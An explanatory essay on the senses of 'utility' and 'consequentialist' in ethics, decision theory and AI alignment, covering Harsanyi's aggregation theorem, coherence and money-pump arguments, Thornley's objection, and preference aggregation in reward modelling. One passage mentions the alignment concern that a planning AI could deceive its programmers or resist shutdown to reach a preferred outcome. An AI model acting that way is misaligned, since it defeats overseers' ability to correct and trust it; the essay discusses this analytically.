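# Utilitarian welfare, decision-theoretic utility and "consequentialist" planning in discussions of AI alignment

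## What "utility" and "consequentialist" mean in ethics, decision theory and AI alignment

The sentence "this AI maximises utility" can mean several things. A moral philosopher may take it to mean that the system makes people's lives go as well as possible overall. To a decision theorist, it means that the system's choices fit a certain numerical pattern, which they could do whether the system promotes happiness, paperclips or misery. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, often take it to mean that the system predicts the results of its actions and acts to bring about a future it prefers. "Consequentialist" is ambiguous in much the same way, since it can refer to a theory of right and wrong or to a style of thinking.

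All of these readings are in current use. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of large language models' preferences, has a section on "utility maximization" in these models. According to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), computer scientists also use "utility" as a proxy for what is good for an individual and add it up to measure social welfare, often without considering alternatives. Specialists have to ask each other what they mean. In a published conversation between the alignment researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed discussing, among other topics, what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions. Arguments about dangerous AI tend to shift between the senses, and three of these shifts are in dispute: from an agent's utility function to welfare, from avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility, and from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals.

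### Utility as welfare

In plain English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, narrowed the word to mean a thing's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" for the party concerned (Broome 1991, *Utility*). By the later nineteenth century, economists such as William Stanley Jevons were using it for the happiness itself. The modern word for this quantity is welfare, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

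Utilitarianism is the moral theory that one ought to bring about the greatest sum of welfare, counting everyone equally. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* separates the textbook version into three parts. The first is hedonism, an account of welfare on which only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. The second is the rule that one combines different people's welfare by adding it up. The third is a duty to do whatever produces the most good.

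A person can drop any one of these and keep the rest. Preference utilitarians replace pleasure with the satisfaction of desires. Prioritarians keep welfare but don't add it up directly, because they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose one policy gives two people welfare levels of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 and 5. A utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total is 10 rather than 9. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of the welfare levels prefers the second, because its total is about 4.24 rather than 4.

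Adding up different people's welfare makes sense only if one unit of welfare in my life is the same size as one unit in yours.

### Utility as a measure of preference

Twentieth-century economists largely dropped happiness from their theory of choice but kept the word "utility", using it for a numerical representation of what an agent prefers. In the simplest version, ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters. If an agent ranks outcome C above B and B above A, then A, B and C can be assigned 0, 1 and 2, or equally 0, 99 and 100.

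Numbers that only rank outcomes cannot guide a choice between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one coin flip yields outcomes numbered 2 or 4 and another yields outcomes numbered 0 or 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the outcomes the same but raises the second flip's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

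John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by asking about the agent's preferences over gambles directly. Their objects are lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. They laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. It may be indifferent between them, but it may not lack a view.
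- *Transitivity.* If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B for sure.
- *Independence.* If the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it keeps that order when both are diluted with the same third thing. "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" ranks at least as high as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C and *p* are.

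Continuity can look absurd when A is death and the gain from B to C is ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who say they would never risk death for ten dollars will still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. The theorem concerns what follows if an agent obeys all four axioms; whether a rational agent must obey them is a separate dispute.

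What follows is that one can assign a number *u* to each outcome so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ,

where outcome x₁ has probability p₁ and so on. The converse holds as well: an agent whose choices fit such an average satisfies all four axioms. The numbers are the agent's VNM utilities, after the theorem's authors, and an agent whose choices fit them is an expected utility maximiser. The agent need not calculate anything, or have ever heard of utility.

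To find the numbers, set the worst outcome, A, at 0 and the best, C, at 1. Then offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a gamble that gives C with some probability and A otherwise. When the chance of C is tiny the agent keeps B, and when it is nearly certain the agent gambles. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which the agent is indifferent, and continuity guarantees that it exists. Say it is 70%. Then

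u(B) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

The number has implications for choices the agent hasn't been asked about. A coin flip between A and B has expected utility 0.35, so the agent ought to be indifferent between it and a 35% chance of C with A otherwise. If the agent isn't indifferent, it has violated one of the axioms.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Setting A at 20 and C at 120 would put B at 90 and leave the agent's ranking of every lottery unchanged, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every lottery's average utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Saying that an outcome has zero utility, or twice the utility of another, is therefore meaningless. The ratio between two gaps does not depend on the scale, so the step from A to B is always 7/3 the size of the step from B to C.

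For the same reason, nobody can add two agents' VNM utilities without some further assumption. Even if you and I both have u(B) = 0.7, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that C might be wonderful for me and only the best of several bad options for you. If all my utilities are doubled, they describe my preferences just as well, but my wishes count twice in the total. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, says that people confuse the theorem with Bentham's utilitarianism, and that the theorem's utilities characterise decisions, not well-being. According to *Lessons from economics*, economists have encouraged the confusion by using "utility" both for a person's good and for a representation of her preferences. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether VNM utility might measure welfare.

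### A theory of rightness and a way of planning

Ethical consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. On this view, if breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of what results, not because someone promised. Utilitarianism is one consequentialist theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates its classical version into eleven claims, of which consequentialism is only one. Because the broad definition doesn't restrict which consequences matter, it includes even implausible theories, such as one on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas.

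In AI alignment, "consequentialist" usually describes how an agent chooses. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a page from the reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on alignment, defines it as selecting policies based on their predicted consequences. The agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. In the page's example, you go to the airport so that you will later be in Oxford, not because you like airports. A chess program that searches ahead does the same within the game, picking moves by where they and the opponent's replies are likely to lead.

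This definition doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a burglar planning a break-in is a consequentialist in the cognitive sense, whatever he believes about ethics.

Consequentialist planning requires forecasting outcomes and ranking them. Arbital gives the example of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. We can conclude that it would improve its own intelligence only if we assume that it can forecast what happens if it does and if it doesn't, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, and that it acts on its ranking. The range of the forecasts also matters. A chess program forecasts only what happens on the board, whereas a person can see that winning the game wins the tournament, and that the prize money will rent a car to fetch milk. Alignment writers worry about this wider planning because it can find steps such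 as deceiving the programmers or resisting shutdown, if those lead to the preferred outcome.

Some systems get similar results without forecasting, and Arbital calls these "pseudoconsequentialist". Natural selection is the main example. Saying that spiders build webs because webs will catch prey is a fair approximation, but no part of the process looks ahead. Spiders build webs because past webs caught prey and the spiders that built them left descendants. Similarly, a program that has learned to play the video game Pong may be repeating whatever won last time, with no model of what moving the paddle does. The lack of forecasting matters when the environment changes. For example, natural selection did not immediately adapt when humans invented birth control.

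That difference should limit what one infers from the looser category. Arbital says that reasoning about the worrying strategies relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism". But a Pong policy that only repeats old winning moves cannot invent a response to an off switch that was absent from its training. A selection process might eventually find one after many rounds in which switched-off systems lost, while a planner could find one the first time it faced the switch.

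Technical work uses "consequentialist" in two further senses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the word to the objective on which designers train or run an AI. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, while a "deontological" one scores the actions themselves, as when designers train a system to imitate what humans do. For a coding agent, the outcome is the whole trajectory of prompts, data and test logs that it goes on to observe. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, for a way of choosing that an agent can follow with or without a moral theory. In a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which *On The Independence Axiom* explains, consequentialism means that an agent partway through a series of choices considers only what is still possible and ignores the branches that chance has already closed off.

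### Three agents

An agent can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. The paperclip maximiser, as alignment writers usually describe it, forecasts, plans and ranks gambles by the expected number of paperclips, so it has a VNM utility function. It is not a utilitarian, because it gives no weight to anyone's welfare, and it does not hold a moral theory. A person who believed that the right act is the one that yields the most paperclips would be an ethical consequentialist, though not a utilitarian.

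The next example is a clerk who rejects every form that arrives after noon, never thinks about what happens to the applicants, and believes that following the rule is right whatever the consequences. The clerk doesn't need to predict anything. Whether a VNM utility function fits the clerk's choices depends on what counts as an outcome, particularly whether an outcome can include "the clerk followed the rule". The example works only if the rule is simple, because, as Arbital warns, an AI imitating a human who plans must represent the planning somewhere inside itself.

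The remaining agent is a utilitarian who dislikes risk, but risk aversion alone does not break the axioms. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. She prefers a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species to one with an even chance of 100 or none, although the gamble averages 50. In the discussion under the forum version, *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a commenter objected that perhaps Sheila doesn't value 100 units of pleasure more than twice as much as 49. If her VNM utility rises more slowly than pleasure in this way, she is still an expected utility maximiser. Pettigrew replied that this explanation doesn't work for a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

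Put that pattern in terms of total welfare. Our utilitarian prefers a certain 2,400 units to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, with nothing otherwise in both cases. If she had a VNM utility function, her first preference would require, after cancelling the 66% that both options share,

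0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0),

and her second would require the reverse. No assignment of numbers satisfies both. She has violated independence, because her ranking changed with the part that the options had in common.

She need not be confused, because both of her choices follow from one consistent rule. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. With R(*p*) = *p*^1.2 applied to welfare, the sure 2,400 beats a gamble worth about 2,398, and the 33% chance beats the 34% chance by about 661 to 658.

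Pettigrew thinks she is still a utilitarian, because utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best and leaves open how to choose when one doesn't know what an act will bring about. Many consequentialists would add that morality requires maximising expected goodness, which she doesn't do, but that requirement is separate from the ranking of outcomes. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) prove utilitarian-style theorems about combining individuals' interests in which expected utility is an optional assumption.

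| Agent | Utilitarian | Ethical consequentialist | VNM utility function | Consequentialist cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | No | No, it holds no moral view | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-following clerk | No | No | Depends on what counts as an outcome | No |
| Utilitarian with Allais's preferences | Yes, on Pettigrew's reading | Yes | No | Yes |

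## Whether an agent's utility function measures welfare

The VNM axioms include nothing about anyone's welfare, but the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that they lead to utilitarianism when applied to a whole society as well as to each person in it.

He was filling a gap left by the older utilitarians, who told people to add up welfare but barely explained why. Greaves points out that Bentham simply tells the reader to sum, and that John Stuart Mill infers that the general happiness is a good to everyone together from the claim that each person's happiness is a good to that person.

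### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over what happens to them. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys the VNM axioms.
- The overall ranking, which orders the lotteries from better to worse all things considered, obeys them too.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking, and if someone also ranks it strictly higher, the overall ranking does the same.

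It follows that the overall ranking has a VNM utility function U that is a sum of the individuals' VNM utilities, each on a suitable scale:

U(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … .

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this using only fruit and coin flips. Here is a shortened version. Ann likes apples, Bo likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first coin flip, heads gives Ann an apple and Bo a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bo a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bo a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both flips and Bo has an even chance of a strawberry in both, so neither of them prefers one flip to the other. By unanimity the two flips are equally good overall. Writing Ann's fruit first, that means

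½U(apple, strawberry) + ½U(coconut, coconut) = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry).

The zero of a VNM scale is arbitrary, so set U(coconut, coconut) at 0. Then

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

If we vary Ann's fruit while Bo keeps his coconut, unanimity makes the overall ranking match Ann's, so the first term on the right is Ann's VNM utility on some scale. Likewise, the second term is Bo's.

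The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bo. Harsanyi relied on this in 1955 without stating it. Although the theorem is not in doubt, his proof contains a mistake, so many later works, including *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), supply new proofs.

The premises are more open to challenge. Someone who values equality for its own sake can object to the step with the two coin flips, because the first flip gives Ann and Bo good or bad luck together and the second always favours one of them. Greaves mentions this objection to the unanimity premise, and others doubt that the overall ranking should obey independence. But Harsanyi and his best-known critics disagree about what follows if all three premises are true.

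Harsanyi's answer was utilitarianism. If VNM utility measures welfare, then U is total welfare, even though none of the premises assumed that welfare should be added. In his second argument, a rational observer ranks societies while facing an equal chance of being anyone in them. Such an observer would maximise the members' average utility, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the sum. The economist Paul Samuelson called these results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism".

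### The objection from Sen and Weymark

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that Harsanyi had never shown that VNM utility measures welfare. If people rank outcomes by their own welfare, their VNM utility must rise whenever their welfare does, but not necessarily in proportion.

Suppose we must divide resources between two people. Division A gives them welfare levels of 100 and 0, and division B gives them 36 each. Suppose also that each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare.

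| Division | Welfare levels | Total welfare | VNM utilities | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| B | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

If U is the unweighted sum of these utilities, B is better, but a utilitarian has to choose A. So all of Harsanyi's premises can be true while utilitarianism is false, and prioritarianism is the view that fits them here.

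The square root describes how these people handle risk. Each would take a welfare level of 36 for certain over a coin flip between 100 and 0, because the square root of 36 is 6 and the flip's expected square root is only 5, although its expected welfare is 50. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the lasting lesson of the theorem is that, given the premises and if it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, the right attitude to inequality in welfare matches the right attitude to risk in welfare. To get utilitarianism, one would have to show that a lottery is better for a person exactly when its expected welfare is higher. They concede that this is implausible at first sight, but suggest that risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice because the premises force everyone to share one attitude to risk. That seems to me a weak defence of neutrality, since everyone could equally well be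 mildly risk-averse.

Harsanyi and Sen argued about this in print but made little progress. Sen accepted that VNM numbers add up in the way the theorem requires, but denied that "welfare" has to mean those numbers. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while hiding it behind a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

### Greaves's reply

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that Sen and Weymark's question has no definite content. She suggests that before decision theory, people who used the word "well-being" had a reasonably clear idea of which lives were better than others, but their usage did not settle how much better.

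She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Until someone picks a meaning, there is no answer to whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. She thinks Harsanyi picked a meaning for "well-being", much as physicists after Einstein had to decide whether "mass" would mean rest mass or relativistic mass.

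Her reply implies that the figures 100, 36 and 0 in the two divisions mean nothing until we say what determines the distances between them. If lotteries determine them, the welfare levels are 10, 6 and 0, division B has more total welfare, and the counterexample fails.

Sen and Weymark need another way to fix the scale. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable steps of pleasure between two states, or measuring welfare by something physical, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. She sees no reason why either number should track how much a change matters to the person, whereas VNM utilities come from judgements about which gains are worth which risks. She calls her conclusion tentative.

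Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a rival way to construct a welfare scale that looks harder to dismiss. It uses judgements about whether exchanging *x* for *y* is a bigger improvement than exchanging *z* for *w*. Enough consistent judgements fix a scale without lotteries, by a method that dates from 1936, before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. People do make such judgements. Greaves herself treats it as a platitude that a hundred dollars helps a person more when she is very poor than when she is comfortable. If these judgements are precise enough, whether they agree with VNM utility is a substantive question, and Sen and Weymark were right to ask it. But they may be too rough, in which case Greaves's diagnosis looks correct.

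Her defence also applies only if each person's ranking is about how good the lotteries are *for that person*, whereas Harsanyi took it to be about what the person prefers. The two coincide only if a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, and people often prefer things for the sake of others. Suppose a husband and wife each give one unit of utility to their own survival and one to the other's, while single people give one unit to their own survival only. Saving the couple then scores 4 and saving three single people scores 3, even though the second option saves more lives. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser's utility function represents how it ranks outcomes, not how well they go for the machine or whether it has any welfare.

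### Comparing one person with another

Even if VNM utility perfectly measured each person's welfare taken separately, its arbitrary scale would still be a problem for Harsanyi's sum. Suppose Ann's utilities for options X and Y are 1 and 0, and Bo's are 0 and 0.8. X has the higher sum, 1 to 0.8. Doubling all of Bo's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged, but Y then has the higher sum, 1.6 to 1.

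Harsanyi's theorem guarantees only that *some* choice of scales makes the sum match the overall ranking, so we must already know that ranking to find the right scale for Bo. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that, even on her reading, Harsanyi established only a weighted utilitarianism, in which one person's welfare may count for more than another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights by adding a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. We can apply this principle only if we can already tell when Ann and Bo are equally well off.

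Disciplines differ on whether utilities can be compared between people. *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of Harvard teaching slides by Kopec and Wang, quotes computer scientists for whom comparable utilities are "rarely disputed" and an economist for whom such comparisons are "scientifically impossible". Kopec and Wang describe a possible way to make them. If I know what it would be like to be Bo, with Bo's tastes, receiving Y, I can ask whether that is better than being Ann and receiving X. If everyone in the group can make these comparisons, including for lotteries, and they all agree, the group has a common utility scale.

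A simpler method is to give everyone's numbers the same range or total. In Kopec and Wang's class exercise, students score four snacks with numbers that must sum to 1. The scores can then be added across students, but a vegan who can eat only one of the snacks has the same total as someone who barely minds which one arrives. Choosing a rule is a moral decision about how much each person's preferences count.

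### Three common confusions

Online discussions of rationality and AI often skip these steps. In the LessWrong post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz notes that an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between an even chance of utility 10 or 0 and a certain utility of 5. An average utilitarian is likewise indifferent between two people having utilities of 10 and 0 and both having 5. Goetz argues that if the VNM axioms are right for one person's possible futures, they are probably right for a population too, and average utilitarianism follows.

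Goetz's argument is bolder than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi applied the axioms to lotteries and used unanimity to connect the individuals to the group, whereas Goetz replaces the lotteries with groups of people. Independence requires that adding the same person to two populations never changes which is better. One commenter observed that anyone who cares about the gap between the best-off and the worst-off will reject this, because the new person can widen the gap more in one population than in the other. Even if we grant the axioms, they show only that we should average *some* function of how people fare. That function could be the square root of welfare, which would again favour the 36 and 36.

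Adding up different people's utility functions is a separate mistake. *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong post, calls it a type error, which in programming means applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. It notes that the axioms assign a utility to each outcome, not to each pair of a person and an outcome. If an agent cares what other people want, that concern belongs in the agent's own utility function. The warning is too strong if it means that comparing people is impossible, but the comparison does have to come from outside the VNM theorem. Engineers sometimes supply it without comment. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) defines "utilitarian welfare" as the mean of its estimated utilities across users.

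The remaining confusion is the assumption that anything with a utility function is a utilitarian. "Utilitarianism means computing a utility function", one participant wrote under Goetz's post. By that definition the paperclip maximiser would be a utilitarian. Another participant pointed out that most expected utility maximisers are not utilitarians. Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to spread talk of utility functions in AI alignment, makes the same point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He writes that the idea that all lives have equal value is utilitarianism, which is "a whole 'nother separate different philosophy". A hospital administrator who values one child's life as much as the lives of five grandparents can be coherent in Yudkowsky's sense.

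### Adding fitted utilities when training AI

Developers of language models face Harsanyi's problem in practice. They show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, fit a single reward score to these preferences, and train the model to increase that score. People disagree, so the score has to combine their preferences somehow.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the usual method ranks responses by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, rather than a sum of utilities.

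In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) want the average of users' utilities instead, and cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason. In their example of how the usual method can go wrong, 70% of users value a response at 1 unit above the alternative, and the other 30% value it at 10 units below. The response's average utility relative to the alternative is therefore −2.3. But because choices are noisy, the first group picks the response about 73% of the time and the second almost never. The response wins about 51% of comparisons, so the usual method gives it the higher score.

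Their alternative fits only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if users' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated users built from real people's survey answers, it cut disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% to 8%. It would not fix the 70–30 example, where tastes are lopsided and the majority prefers the response with lower average utility.

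Aouad and colleagues need a common unit to define the average, and they get one by assuming that every user's choices contain the same amount of random noise. A user whose utilities for two responses differ by *d* then picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Suppose Ann picks X over Y 73% of the time and Bo picks Y over X 69% of the time. Their fitted gaps are 1 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, and the sum favours X. If Bo starts reading the responses more carefully and picks Y 83% of the time, his gap becomes 1.6 and the sum favours Y, even if he cares no more about the result than before.

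Harsanyi's theorem can't justify that unit. It also doesn't apply directly to these utilities, because they are utilities of definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's come from preferences over lotteries, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. To use the theorem, one would have to assume that how consistently people choose a response reflects the risks they would take to get it. To call the resulting sum welfare, one would also have to answer Sen and Weymark's objection.

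## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximising expected utility

People often break the VNM axioms, so it isn't obvious why an AI should obey them. The usual reason given in AI alignment is that an agent that breaks them will sooner or later waste something it wants. This is a coherence argument, which holds that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and at least as good in all the others.

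The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2007, when he tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the assumption that an agent has no exploitable weaknesses. In one of his examples, a person prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them. Yudkowsky developed the argument at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

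### Pizza, hospital budgets and the Allais gambles

Yudkowsky starts with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and one penny less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, where each trade is acceptable to the agent but the series leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have prevented this loss.

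In his next example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which saves three lives, or a liver transplant for $1 million, which saves one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid this kind of waste, he must behave as if he had one price for a life, say $500,000, accepting options that cost less per life and rejecting those that cost more. (Options too large for his remaining budget are an exception.) He needn't care about money or have a figure in mind. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, any price in that range fits his choices equally well.

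The reasoning also applies to agents who want several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges.

None of this involves risk. An agent can also face a sure loss because of the probabilities it assigns. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. This person would trade one apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, because they expect to get 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They then lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

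To show that an agent should also multiply its utilities by its probabilities, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's gambles:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people pick A in choice 1 and B in choice 2. Set the utility of nothing at 0, of $1 million at 1 and of $5 million at *x*. The two preferences then require

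1 > 0.9*x* and 0.45*x* > 0.5.

The first puts *x* below 1.11 and the second puts it above 1.11, so no utility function fits both.

Choice 2 is the same as a coin flip that gives you nothing on heads and choice 1 on tails. Suppose a switch determines which option you get on tails, and it starts at A. Before the flip you prefer B, so you pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, you now prefer A, the certain million, so you pay another penny to move it back. You end up with the option you would have had without touching the switch, but you have lost two pennies. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing whichever way the switch is set, and you have lost one penny.

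According to Mongin's *The Allais paradox* (2019), Allais offered his gambles as an argument about "the rational man", not about how real people choose. On that view, the preferences could be reasonable and the axiom wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that someone might value the feeling of certainty, but he asks whether a minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. For an expected utility maximiser, that depends on whether the extra $4 million would improve their life at least a ninth as much as the first million did.

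### The theorem behind the examples

In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist"; he doesn't present them as proofs. He also says repeatedly that an agent need only behave *as if* it had a utility function. Perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he thinks a machine much smarter than we are would probably look coherent to us, because we couldn't spot its mistakes.

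For the full case he relies on a family of theorems, especially the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't demonstrate simply. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it is the best policy on average under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state of the world a probability above zero.

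For example, a farmer who cares only about the size of her harvest can plant rice, which yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and none in a dry one, or wheat, which does the reverse. Beans yield 4 tonnes either way. Beans are never the best crop on average, whatever the chance of a wet year, because either rice or wheat always averages at least 5 tonnes. Beans are also dominated, because planting half the field with rice and half with wheat yields 5 tonnes in any year. If beans yielded 6 tonnes, nothing would dominate them, and they would be the best crop on average whenever the chance of a wet year was between 40% and 60%. A farmer who planted them would be acting as if she believed the chance was in that range, even if she had never thought about it.

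### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems alignment writers cite states that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. The VNM theorem isn't about losses or trades. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it requires a number for every outcome, like the tonnes in the farmer's harvest. Such numbers can be derived from preferences only if the preferences are already complete and transitive.

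Completeness fails when an agent has a preferential gap, meaning that it has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them is slightly improved. If two envelopes each contain ten dollars, you are indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to one would make you prefer it. But if you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may have no preference, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg.

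A gap seems to expose you to a money pump. Call the egg with the dollar A, the egg alone A-minus, and the album B. You prefer A to A-minus but have no preference between B and either of them. If you start with A, you might swap it for B and then swap B for A-minus, losing a dollar through two swaps you had no reason to refuse.

You had no reason to accept the trades either. Thornley points out that you can protect yourself by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. So if you have given up A for B, you keep B when someone offers you A-minus.

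Following the rule never requires you to act against your preferences. Suppose you gave up A in order to choose later between B and C. You could foresee that choice, so you wouldn't have given up A if both B and C were worse. If B is worse than A, the rule requires you to take C. That would go against your preferences only if you preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so you wouldn't have given up A.

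The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that you know which trades are coming and that you can predict your own later choices. If you lose money because you couldn't foresee a trade, your preferences aren't necessarily at fault.

Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three cannot be used against an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley raises the same objection to Omohundro's argument, which does not cover completeness or continuity.

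### Is his definition too narrow?

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They propose using money pumps to show that preferences must be complete and transitive, and then applying the complete class theorem. This would give the missing result only if the money pump against gaps worked, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids that pump. The pizza example doesn't establish transitivity either, because it only rules out cycles. An agent could still prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C.

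Another reply is that the VNM theorem was never the main one. VNM takes probabilities as given, whereas Wald's theorem and a related one by the statistician Leonard Savage derive them. Yudkowsky's essay does rest on Wald's theorem rather than VNM. But both Wald's and Savage's theorems also assume complete preferences, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. Idealised financial markets are a further difficulty, because they can avoid wasting resources without behaving like any single expected utility maximiser.

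Defenders have also compared agents with gaps to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they don't want anything. An agent with enough gaps might be safe for the same reason. Thornley answers that an agent can have gaps and still be as powerful as you like.

A more promising reply is that an agent following Thornley's rule is not very different from an expected utility maximiser, because once it has swapped A for B, it treats B as if it were better than A-minus. Thornley agrees when there is only one gap, but says that an agent with many could behave quite differently. He also grants that training may well produce something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he denies that the threat of sure losses would turn a capable agent into one if it didn't start that way. If he is right, whether an AI system maximises expected utility depends on how developers train it.

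### Sticking to a plan

Thornley's rule works because the agent remembers what it turned down. It refuses to swap B for A-minus if it used to have A, but might accept otherwise. An agent that violates independence can use its past in a similar way.

The March 2026 LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* starts from Hammond's result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and is also "consequentialist" in the decision theorist's sense, choosing at each point by looking only at what can still happen. The post points out that carrying out plans is enough on its own to stop the money pump. So an agent that carries out its plans but isn't consequentialist in this sense can violate independence without being exploited.

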